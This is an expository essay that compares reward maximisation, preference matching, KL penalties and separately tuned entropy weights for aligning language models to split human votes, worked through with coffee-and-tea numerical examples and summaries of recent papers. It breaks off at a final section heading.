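Matching can do far worse than reward maximisation on the same measure, even when users agree. Suppose everyone values one response at 1 and 9,999 others at 0, and picks the good one over any other 99% of the time. The good response has odds of 99 to 1 against each of the others, but with 9,999 of them its choice probability is 99/(99 + 9,999), or about 1%. A matching policy therefore has a distortion of about 100, while a policy that maximises reward gives the good response every time.

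### The minority that never gets its answer

Average utility can be high even when the same users miss out every time. If the same 40% of users are in the minority on every prompt, a policy that always follows the majority never gives them the response they prefer. Matching gives it to them 40% of the time, but the majority then gets its preferred response 60% of the time instead of always.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how we combine people's interests. Halpern and colleagues discuss *Nash welfare*, which multiplies users' utilities instead of averaging them. In the 60/40 case, always giving A scores zero on this measure because the users who prefer B never get it. The product is highest when the policy gives A exactly 60% of the time, as matching does.

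Defenders of reward maximisation can reply that randomising is a crude way to help a minority, because it often gives B to people who want A. A model with some information about the user can do better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user, each of which values only one of two responses. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 1/2, while one that chooses according to the user's type achieves 1.

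They also tested personalisation on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. A single NLHF policy had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, which were defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. A policy that accounted for group membership reduced this to 1.08.

The same experiment supports the objection. Training a single policy on everyone's votes raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than choosing among the coffees at random, which had a worst-group distortion of 1.12. Random choice did worse than the single NLHF policy when a language model, playing people of various backgrounds, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Its worst-group distortion was 1.74, against 1.36 for the NLHF policy, partly because two of the explanations were wrong and random choice picked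 them as often as the others.

Personalisation helps only if the model has useful information about the user. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow what people read and reinforce views they already hold. A model can avoid guessing by asking, "Do you prefer coffee or tea?" If 60% of users prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, always suggesting coffee disappoints 40% of them, so a question that settles the matter is worthwhile unless the extra step bothers users more than the wrong suggestions would. It may well not be worthwhile for a small request or for an automated task with nobody available to reply.

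The model can also put several views in one response, and maximising reward will sometimes favour this without any change to the objective. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry rewards, fitted without restrictions, rank responses by their *Borda score*, the share of comparisons that a response wins against randomly drawn alternatives. Suppose the third response to the drink prompt is "Coffee or tea would both be good". Of 100 people, 40 rank coffee first, the combined response second and tea last. Another 35 rank tea first, the combined response second and coffee last. The remaining 25 rank the combined response first, coffee second and tea last. If labelers compare every pair equally often, the combined response wins 62.5% of its comparisons, coffee wins 52.5% and tea wins 35%. Maximising reward therefore leads the model to mention both drinks every time, although only a quarter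 of people rank that response first. A matching policy would name only one drink in about 55% of its responses.

Critics of Borda scoring object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. For a question about a disputed policy, most users may want a response that sets out the main positions. But a user who asks for a poem or a name for a dog usually wants a single suggestion, and a compromise between two tastes may please neither.

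## The case for matching preference probabilities

Xiao and colleagues instead want a model to reflect how people's preferences are split. If 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, they want the model to suggest coffee 70% of the time. They argue that the usual training objective prevents this even when every earlier step has gone perfectly. They released the paper in 2024 and revised it in 2025. According to the University of Pennsylvania, where Xiao is a postdoctoral researcher, it appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* on statistical science in artificial intelligence.

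The moral appeal of matching is clearest when the vote is close, because giving the minority its share then pleases nearly as many users as always siding with the majority. A vote can also be close because people have no strong preference. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two synonyms, and argue that this kind of variation is worth preserving. A small KL weight can make a model strongly favour a word that people only slightly prefer, while a matching policy keeps the near-even split.

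A trained model can misrepresent people's preferences because the labellers were unlike its users, or because the reward model fitted the labellers' votes badly. Better data and more careful fitting reduce these errors. Xiao and colleagues describe a third error, *algorithmic bias*, that would remain even then. It occurs when the optimal policy under the training objective does not match people's choice probabilities.

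*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates these errors with a formula. It uses the *collision probability*, C, which is the chance that two responses drawn independently from a policy are identical. If p is the target distribution and π* is the best policy under the objective, then, averaging over training runs,

C(trained policy) − C(p) = [C(trained policy) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(p)].

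More data, a larger model and better optimisation can shrink the gap between the trained policy and π*, but not the gap between π* and p.

For the drinks, the 70/30 vote has a collision probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. With the 40/60 reference model, the best policy under a KL penalty has a collision probability of 0.52 at β = 1 and 0.999 at β = 0.1. The objective can therefore make responses too varied or too uniform. According to the paper, which one happens depends on the reward, the reference model and the target. The right amount of variety is also not enough for matching, because a policy that suggested coffee 30% of the time and tea 70% would have the same collision probability as the vote, with the shares reversed.

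### Deriving the regulariser

Xiao and colleagues look for a function R of a response's own probability that, when added to the reward, makes the matching policy the best one for any set of rewards. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)],

where the probabilities π_i must add up to 1. The Lagrangian adds λ(Σ π_i − 1) to this sum. Setting its derivative with respect to π_i to zero gives the first-order condition

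r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + λ = 0.

The matching policy has to satisfy this condition. Its probabilities are π_i = exp(r_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r_j) over all responses, so r_i = log π_i + log Z. Substituting this for r_i leaves

R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = −log π_i + c′,

where c′ = −λ − log Z is the same for every response to the prompt.

The next step treats π as a continuous variable, which requires c′ to be the same for every value of π. With at least three possible responses, it is. Any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can occur together in one matching policy, so they share the same c′. Any two probabilities at all can each be paired with a third, much smaller one, so they share it too. Differentiating both sides with respect to π then gives what Xiao and colleagues call the preference matching differential equation:

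πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating twice gives πR = −π log π + C₁π + C₂, and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

If coffee and tea were the only possible responses, other regularisers would also work. For example, adding π/2 − π²/3 to R would raise the objective by 1/6 for every policy, so it would not change which policy is best. Language models have far more than two possible responses, so this exception does not matter in practice.

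### Why the constants don't matter

The average of C₁ over the policy's responses is C₁. The average of C₂/π is Σ π_i × C₂/π_i, which equals C₂ times the number of possible responses, provided the policy gives each of them nonzero probability. Both averages are constant, so neither affects which policy is best.

C₁ can still be useful. Setting it to minus the average reward centres the rewards on zero, and setting it to minus the log of the number of responses gives the KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference model.

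The term with C₂ looks much like the method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability. The average of that ratio is also constant if the probability in the denominator changes with the policy, so the method affects training only if the algorithm holds that probability fixed while it updates the policy. The policy then settles where r/π is equal for all outcomes, which makes their probabilities proportional to their rewards. Applying the method to exp(r) instead of r would be a different way to target the choice probabilities.

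### Proving that the regulariser works

The derivation shows that no other smooth regulariser of this form can work. To show that this one does, Xiao and colleagues drop the constants and rewrite the objective. If p_i is the choice probability of response i, then r_i = log p_i + log Z, so

Σ π_i (r_i − log π_i) = log Z − Σ π_i log(π_i/p_i) = log Z − KL(π ‖ p).

As with the general formula, the objective is highest only when the divergence is 0, so the best policy is p.

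For the drinks, log Z is log(7/3 + 1), or 1.20. The matching policy reaches this value, with an average reward of 0.59 and an entropy of 0.61. Always suggesting coffee has a higher average reward, 0.85, but no entropy, so it falls short by 0.36. An even split scores 1.12.

Xiao and colleagues also interpret the objective without appealing to the representation of voters. Suppose an adversary may subtract an amount d_i from the reward of each response, but incurs a penalty of log Σ exp(d_i). The worst case for a policy then equals its average reward plus its entropy. If the policy always suggests coffee, the adversary cuts coffee's reward relative to tea's. Against the matching policy, the adversary's best cuts leave all responses with equal rewards, so changing the policy gains nothing. This makes the matching policy the most cautious choice for a developer who doubts the rewards. However,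 the entropy has a weight of 1 only because of how the penalty is defined. If the penalty were α log Σ exp(d_i/α), the weight would be α. Doubt about the rewards is therefore a reason to include some entropy, but the reason to set its weight to exactly 1 is still to match the votes.

Like the general formula, the proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. If the policy cannot represent the choice probabilities, the same identity shows that the best available policy is the one that minimises KL(π ‖ p). The assumption about training matters more for the comparison with a KL penalty, because developers often stop training early.

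### What the reference model contributes

Xiao and colleagues extend the theorem to regularisers that also depend on the model's response. This adds very little freedom, because C₁ must be the same for every response to a prompt, and C₂ may now differ between responses but still averages out.

A KL penalty breaks this rule. At β = 1, it adds −log π(y|x) + log π_ref(y|x) to the reward. The entropy term has the right weight, but log π_ref(y|x) replaces C₁ and varies between responses. The policy therefore exactly matches the altered reward r + log π_ref instead of r. At any other β, the entropy term also has the wrong weight.

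One might hope to avoid this by measuring the distance from the reference model differently. An *f-divergence* depends on the ratio u = π/π_ref. It averages f(u) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL divergence, while f(u) = −log u gives the *forward KL divergence*, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) derives the best policy for a broad class of these penalties:

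π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × (f′)⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two responses have equal rewards, the second factor is the same for both, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference model. A matching policy would make the two responses equally likely, so no penalty in this class can produce matching if the reference model favours one of them.

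Xiao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a formula that leaves out λ. The omission is harmless for the usual KL penalty, because λ only contributes a common factor. For other divergences it is a mistake, because without λ, adding the same constant to every reward would change the policy, although it cannot change which policy is best. The conclusion still holds because the case of equal rewards is enough to establish it.

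Proponents of matching also point out that the usual KL penalty matches the votes only when the reference model is uniform and β = 1, and that other divergences don't match them even then. The forward KL divergence, for example, gives π = β × π_ref/(λ − r), which under those conditions turns a 70/30 vote into 68/32 and a 99/1 vote into 90/10.

Forward KL leaves some minority responses with more probability than the usual penalty does. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that suggests coffee 10% of the time, the 70/30 vote produces a policy that suggests coffee 90% of the time, compared with 99.8% under the usual penalty. But the policy still suggests tea largely because the reference model suggests it so often. If the reference model suggested tea only 1% of the time, the policy would suggest it 0.1% of the time, although 30% of people prefer it.

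GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty in reinforcement learning has its own target distribution and may concentrate on one region of responses, as the ordinary kind, reverse KL, is usually thought to do. The common intuition that forward KL covers all the good responses therefore does not carry over to these penalties. Changing the divergence can still affect variety. *Beyond Reverse KL* fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Forward KL raised the entropy of the responses from 12.3 to 13.0 but lowered alignment accuracy from 67% to 54%. The extra variety may be welcome, but the penalty does not make it match the shares in the vote.

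### Why stopping early leaves the leaning in place

Training starts from the reference model, so a policy that stops early has had less time to exaggerate the vote. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in an idealised model of training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. If it changes at a rate equal to the reward difference, then after training for a time t with no penalty,

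log odds of the policy = log odds of the reference model + t × log odds of the votes.

This is the formula for a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Stopping earlier, like raising β, gives the votes less weight but leaves the reference model's log odds intact. If the votes are tied, the odds stay where they started.

Adding an entropy term with weight 1 to the same idealised model makes the gap between the policy's log odds and the votes' log odds shrink by a factor of e in each unit of time. Starting from a reference model that suggests coffee 40% of the time, the policy reaches 60% at t = 1 and 69% at t = 3. If training stops early, a matching policy also keeps some of the reference model's leaning, but further training removes it.

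### Two meanings of preference collapse

Researchers use *preference collapse* for two failures with different causes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, apply the term to training without a KL penalty, where the best policy always gives the highest-reward response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this outcome distribution collapse. The response that a minority prefers disappears because the majority's response has a higher reward, even if only slightly higher.

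Raheja and Pochhi credit the term to Xiao and colleagues, who introduced it for a different problem, in which a policy trained with a KL penalty inherits a near-zero probability from the reference model. If the reference odds are 99 to 1 against a response, a policy trained with β = 1 gives it only 8% of the time, even when 90% of people prefer it. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at every β. Xiao and colleagues blur the distinction in an appendix, where they also use the term for cases in which a small β exaggerates a clear majority.

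*SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve problems with checkable answers, names two similar effects. *Mode sharpening* is the concentration of probability on already favoured solutions, and *low-density suppression* is the neglect of solutions that the reference model rarely produces.

The distinction matters because raising β counteracts the collapse onto the top response but strengthens the reference model's influence. If the reference model favours one response over another by a million to one, an 80/20 vote for the less likely response is enough to make the two equally likely at β = 0.1. At β = 1, it would take 999,999 votes in a million. This may explain why Raheja and Pochhi attribute preference collapse to weak regularisation but mode collapse to KL penalties that are too strong.

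Collapse inherited from the reference model need not harm minorities in particular. The reference model can suppress the response most people prefer just as easily as one that few prefer, and the policy then gives the minority's preferred response almost every time. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania describe preference collapse as favouring majority opinions and marginalising minority ones, which fits a policy that always gives the most preferred response.

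### Other models of choice

The logarithm in the regulariser comes from the exponential in the Bradley-Terry model. Xiao and colleagues consider a more general model in which the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

g(r₁)/[g(r₁) + g(r₂)],

where g is any positive, increasing function. They derive a regulariser for it:

R(π) = −g⁻¹(π) + C₁ + [G(g⁻¹(π)) + C₂]/π,

where G is the integral of g. When g is the exponential function, this reduces to −log π plus the same harmless terms as before.

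For other functions, the formula works only if the values of g(r) add up to 1 over all responses. The derivation assumes that the reward equals g⁻¹(π) plus a constant, which is true of the exponential function but not in general. Suppose g(r) = r, so each reward is the "worth" from Bradley's older notation. The formula then gives R = −π/2. With worths of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, the best policy suggests coffee 70% of the time. With worths of 7 and 3, which describe the same 70/30 vote, it suggests coffee every time.

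A simpler solution is to take log g(r) as the new reward, which turns the general model into a Bradley-Terry model, so the ordinary entropy term produces matching. For the drinks, the new rewards are log 7 and log 3, which differ by 0.85, as before. The choice of g therefore affects how a developer should fit and transform the rewards, but it doesn't require a different regulariser.

No choice of g can describe majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose most people prefer coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee. Any set of scores puts the three drinks in order, so it must get at least one of these majorities wrong. Shi, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, describe how to define a matching policy for such preferences as an open problem.

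Shi and colleagues also ask whether Nash learning from human feedback, which can handle cycles in preferences, could produce matching. Its usual payoff is the share of people who prefer one policy's response to a rival policy's. When the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model without ties, the resulting policy always gives the majority's favourite response. They prove that replacing this share with a smooth function of it cannot guarantee that the matching policy is the unique solution, unless the function may depend on the number of possible responses.

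The payoff f leaves an opponent with nothing to exploit only if f(x) + xf′(x) is constant, where x is the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. This equation is much like the one for R, and its solutions have the form f(x) = A/x + B. B must equal C + (n − 1)A, where C is the payoff when both policies give the same response and n is the number of possible responses. When A is 0, all payoffs are equal and every policy is a solution. Otherwise the payoff depends on n, which is enormous and unknown for a language model. The result does not cover games with an added regularisation term, which Shi and colleagues suggest may be crucial, as it was for reward maximisation.

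### Where matching is meant to apply

Xiao and colleagues want a model to match votes only on prompts that have no single correct answer, where the response depends on personal opinions or preferences. They add that the reward model may be too unreliable on some prompts to serve as a target.

This answers the objection about misconceptions, because nobody would match the votes on a factual question. But the objective is the same for both kinds of prompt, so a developer would have to sort the prompts first or vary the entropy weight by prompt.

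Many requests also involve both taste and fact. If someone asks for a drink to have just before bed, 70% of labelers might still choose coffee because they like it. We can't tell from the votes how many of them considered its effect on sleep, so it is unclear how much of the split the model should match.

### Is the reference model's influence a bias?

The theorem shows that training with a KL penalty fails to match the choice probabilities whenever the reference model is not uniform, unless the distortions happen to cancel. This is a bias only if the choice probabilities are the right target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the choice of target as a modelling decision, separate from training a policy to reach it. The standard way to turn rewards into a distribution is to exponentiate and normalise them, but the paper notes that there are others. Multiplying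 the exponentiated rewards by the reference model's probabilities before normalising gives a different target, which the optimum of the KL-penalised objective matches exactly.

Sometimes the reference model's probabilities are plainly skewed by an artefact, and "bias" is the right word. If the model assigns a response a lower probability only because the text is longer, there is no reason to let that affect which drink the fine-tuned model suggests.

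In other cases, the leaning contains information about people. The reference model in the drinks example suggests tea 60% of the time because it learned from contractors' responses, most of which may have recommended tea. Those responses are also evidence of human preferences, even though they came from a different task. Whether to ignore them depends on whose preferences the model should reflect.

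The votes may be less representative than the text used to train the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* observes that most studies recruited labelers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. A matching policy would reproduce such a group's preferences, including any that other users don't share. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that labelers may be unrepresentative, but regard this as a problem to solve in data collection.

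Removing the reference model doesn't make the objective neutral either, because matching treats every distinct text as a separate option. Suppose the model can suggest coffee in three different wordings and tea in only one, and that 70% of people prefer each coffee response to the tea response. A matching policy gives the four responses probabilities in the ratio 7 : 7 : 7 : 3, so it suggests coffee 87.5% of the time. If a reference model suggests coffee half the time, however it divides that probability among the three wordings, maximising reward with a KL penalty (β = 1) multiplies the overall odds of coffee by 7/3. The resulting policy suggests coffee 70% of the time, so in this case the supposedly biased objective reproduces people's preference between the drinks.

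## The case for controlling diversity separately

A KL penalty always gives the entropy weight α and the reference weight β the same value, while matching sets α to 1 and β to 0. Slocum and colleagues argue that developers should tune the two weights separately, and they call this method *Soft Preference Learning*. (The similarly named *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a different loss. Given enough Bradley-Terry data, its solution is a softmax of the rewards, which has the same form as the choice probabilities.)

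Slocum and colleagues share part of the motivation for matching, since they would prefer answers that reflect the range of people's views. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

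They also value variety for a reason unrelated to representing voters. Suppose a model is working on a hard geometry problem that requires coordinates, but only 40% of the preferred solutions in its training data use them. With a neutral reference model and a KL penalty of 0.1, the model uses coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts, so ten attempts have a 16% chance of including at least one that does. Raising α to 0.2 while leaving β at 0.1 increases these figures to 12% and 71%.

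The best amount of variety depends on how many attempts someone can check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose more variety raises p from 1% to 2% on a hard problem and lowers it from 50% to 40% on an easy one. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 72% to 92% on the hard problem and stays near 100% on the easy one. With a single attempt, the same change adds only one percentage point on the hard problem and loses ten on the easy one.

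Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) split the KL penalty in the same way in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, but mostly to reduce variety. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with values of α/β between 0.8 and 1.2. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a ratio of 0.95 raised the average score from 28.8% to 30.7%. When the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem, a ratio of 1.1 worked better. On school mathematics problems, a ratio of 0.9 raised the score from 26.4% to 28.8%, but this gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. Omura and colleagues suggest that less variety helps in mathematics because each problem has one right answer, whereas many programs can solve the same programming problem.

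### Why one weight cannot set both

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's log odds always include the reference model's log odds with a weight of exactly one. If the policy exaggerates majorities, the developer can only raise β, which pulls the policy towards the reference model and doesn't help if that model is itself too narrow. If the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time and the votes are tied, the optimal policy will too, however strong the penalty.

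With separate weights, a developer can set both multipliers, 1/α for the votes' log odds and β/α for the reference model's log odds. In the tied example, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 reduces coffee's share from 99% to 61%.

However, the ratio β/α still determines both how much the reference model's relative probabilities for coffee and tea affect the policy and how strongly the reference model suppresses garbled text. Suppose the reference model makes a garbled response a million times less probable than a sensible one, and the reward model scores them equally. A KL penalty preserves that factor of a million at any β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor falls to a thousand, and with α = 1 and β = 0.1 it falls to four. There are vastly more garbled texts than sensible ones, so with a factor of only four, excluding them depends mostly on low scores from the reward model.

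### Training with two weights

In reinforcement learning, a developer can set the weights separately by adding an entropy bonus to the usual KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for a penalty of weight β and a bonus of weight η, which matches the general formula with α = β + η. Such bonuses are commonly used to encourage exploration, but Slocum and colleagues note that they tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than those Soft Preference Learning requires.

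Slocum and colleagues also give a version that needs no separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the general formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + α log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

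loss = −log σ( α log [π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where y_w is again the chosen response and y_l the other one. With α = β, this is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), so an existing DPO program needs only one changed coefficient.

For the 70/30 vote on drinks, the average loss is lowest when the expression in the outer brackets equals 0.85 for coffee over tea. With the 40/60 reference model and β = 0.1, DPO reaches this value when the policy suggests coffee 99.97% of the time. With α = 0.2, that figure falls to 98.3%, because the loss multiplies the policy's log odds by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

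### Temperature on whole responses and on tokens

Users can usually vary the diversity of a model's outputs by setting a *temperature*, T, without retraining the model. At each step, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even.

The ratio α/β does the same to complete responses, because

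π_ref^(β/α) × exp(r/α) = [π_ref × exp(r/β)]^(β/α).

The square brackets contain the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, before rescaling. Slocum and colleagues call α/β the global temperature.

The same responses can rank differently under the two kinds of temperature. Suppose a model begins with "Coffee" 60% of the time and "Tea" 40%. After "Coffee" it adds "black" 70% of the time and "white" 30%, and after "Tea" it always stops. The table shows how often each response appears.

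| Response | Original model | Temperature 2 on whole responses | Temperature 2 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, black | 42 | 38 | 33 |
| Coffee, white | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| Tea | 40 | 37 | 45 |

Black coffee is the most common response in the original model, and it stays so under whole-response temperature, which preserves the ranking of responses by probability. Under token-level temperature, tea becomes the most common response, because black coffee loses probability both when the model chooses between coffee and tea and when it chooses between black and white, while tea gains probability at the first step and has no second step.

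Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that whole-response and token-level temperature generally produce different distributions. Whole-response temperature weights a first token by raising the probability of each response that begins with it to the power 1/T, then adding the results. Token-level temperature adds the probabilities before taking the power, so it ignores how the total is divided among those responses. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates this with a temperature of 1/2, which sharpens the distribution. Its example model begins with token *a* 60% of the time and nearly always follows it with the same second token. It begins with *b* the other 40% of the time and follows it equally often with either of two tokens. Whole-response temperature reduces the share of responses beginning with *b* to 21%, because neither of the two is very probable on its own,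 while token-level temperature reduces it only to 31%.

Whole-response temperature also has a more predictable effect on variety than token-level temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain that raising the temperature of a complete distribution always raises its entropy, unless all options are already equally likely. If one option is the most probable, the result is also the closest distribution to the original, measured by KL divergence, among all those with the same entropy as the result. Neither guarantee holds for token-level temperature. In their counterexample, the first token is a 51/49 choice. The slightly likelier token leads to another 51/49 choice, and the other leads to an almost certain one. Raising the token-level temperature from 0.1 to 0.33 lowers the entropy from 1.08 to 1.06, because the model more often takes the branch where the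 second token is almost certain. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters in real language models.

Slocum and colleagues report that token-level temperatures just above 1 often lead to unintelligible text, while Soft Preference Learning stays fairly coherent at much higher global temperatures. The difference between the two kinds of temperature can't fully explain this, because they would give identical results if the probabilities at each step did not depend on earlier tokens. The training method may also contribute. Its policy starts from a fluent model, and its loss compares only recorded responses, so training never directly rewards garbled text.

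Applying whole-response temperature to a model already in use is difficult because the exact calculation requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating a response from a random position onwards, then keeping or rejecting the new version based on how probable each version is. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that samplers of this kind are inaccurate with realistic amounts of computation. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) instead fine-tune one model on a range of whole-response temperatures, so that users can choose one later. Soft Preference Learning fixes the ratio during training, so changing it requires retraining.

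### Rescaling the rewards of good responses

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) propose changing the rewards instead of the weights. The usual objective often specifies a narrow target, so they design one that gives a high probability to every response above some standard of quality.

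To find rewards that achieve this, start from the best policy's log odds between two responses under a KL penalty:

log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The two responses are equally probable when the right-hand side is zero, which requires

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β × (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

The response that is less probable under the reference model needs a higher reward, by exactly this amount. A single β will rarely satisfy the equation for every pair, so GX-Chen and colleagues keep β fixed and adjust the rewards.

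They set a reward threshold τ and call every response at or above it good. Among the good responses, they pick the one that the reference model finds most probable as an *anchor*, z. Each good response y then receives the new reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

while responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. For any good response, substituting r̄ into the formula for the best policy gives

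π_ref(y) × exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so all good responses are equally probable. GX-Chen and colleagues call the method *mode anchored reward augmentation*, or MARA.

Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 36% of the time, tea 54% and water 10%, and people's choice probabilities are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 2. If the threshold equals tea's reward, coffee and tea both count as good, and tea is the anchor. Tea keeps its reward of 0, and coffee's reward falls from 0.85 to 0.04. The table shows the percentage of the time the best policy suggests each drink.

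| Objective | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, α = β = 0.1 | 99.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Separate weights, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 98.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Separate weights, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 59 | 26 | 15 |
| Matching, α = 1, β = 0 | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| KL penalty of 0.1 with rescaled rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 | 0.2 |

Raising α makes the whole distribution more even, so water becomes more likely along with tea. Rescaling evens out only the good responses, so water stays rare.

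The rescaled target does not match the choice probabilities, since it would give coffee and tea equal shares even if 99% of people preferred coffee, as long as tea stayed above the threshold. For the 70/30 vote between coffee and tea, an even split gives half of users the drink they prefer, compared with 58% under matching and 70% if the model always suggests coffee. Equal shares make more sense when the reward measures whether a response works. For example, two valid proofs, or two molecules that bind to a target protein, may both be worth having, regardless of how often the reference model produces each.

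The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If it were slightly above tea's reward, only coffee would count as good, and tea's share would drop from 49.9% to 0.03%. Developers can set a fixed threshold when they know the range of the rewards. Otherwise, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch of sampled responses. The algorithm rescales only responses that the policy generates during training, so it can't promote a good response that never appears in the samples.

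GX-Chen and colleagues add that an entropy term exaggerates reward differences just as a KL penalty does. When the term's weight, α, is 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 produces odds of about 10⁴³ to 1. This is a fair criticism of small weights, but it doesn't apply to matching, where α = 1. The same difference then gives odds of 1.1 to 1, which are the odds that annotators prefer the higher-reward response.

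A spread-out target may not be enough if the policy cannot represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with very small models that choose each token based only on the previous one. After training with β = 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs were valid, but their average distance from the intended target was 0.70, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Another model of the same kind came within 0.36 of the target. Large language models are far more flexible, so the problem may be milder for them, but GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about the best policy does not rule it out.

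### Giving up the matching guarantee

If a developer tunes the weights, Xiao and colleagues' theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy reproduces the choice probabilities. A developer who picks α because the model then scores well on a benchmark can't justify how often the model gives a response by pointing to the share of people who prefer it.

Slocum and colleagues say that their method recovers proportional representation at α = 1, but in their formal statement the reference model still weights the result. For example, if people vote 70/30 for coffee, β = 0.1 and the reference model's odds are a million to one against coffee, the policy suggests coffee only 37% of the time. Exact shares require α = 1 and either β = 0 or a neutral reference model.

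They defend a compromise by arguing that full proportionality reduces quality. They found that the method worked best somewhere between α = β and α = 1, with too little diversity at low global temperatures and declining quality at high ones. They suggest that noisy votes may be one reason, because exaggerating the majority then corrects some of the errors. In the dataset used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and other researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

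In practice, the compromise can be much closer to the usual objective than to matching. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 and used a global temperature of 2 for their sample stories and political answers, which means α = 0.2. With a neutral reference model and a 70/30 vote, the best policy at that setting gives the two responses probabilities of 98.6% and 1.4%. A global temperature of 4 gives 89% and 11%, and the policy reproduces the vote only at 10. Their mathematics experiments used temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2, which leave the minority's response with about 0.1% or less. These settings may well produce useful variety, especially over many attempts, but they give minorities far less than a proportional share.

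*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proposes setting the balance by maximising entropy alone, subject to a minimum level of quality. If average reward measures quality and the minimum is high enough to constrain the policy, the best policy is proportional to exp(r/α), where the minimum determines α. A developer may find it easier to choose an acceptable level of quality than an entropy weight, but the policy matches the votes only if the resulting α happens to be 1.

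The argument from noise also applies only to prompts where labelers disagree because some of them made mistakes. Where they disagree because their tastes differ, exaggerating the majority's preference removes the variety that Soft Preference Learning is meant to protect. Training uses the same α for both kinds of prompt.

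## Do split votes record disagreement or error?

Suppose a question has one true answer, and each labeler picks it 90% of the time. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly learns a 90/10 split, so a matching policy gives the false answer to one user in ten. Maximising reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and a reference model that favours neither answer, reduces this to about one in 3.5 billion. But suppose the same 90/10 vote comes from people choosing between coffee and tea. Maximising reward then produces a model that almost never suggests the drink a tenth of people want. The votes are identical, so the better objective depends on why the labelers split.

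### What a 70/30 split can mean

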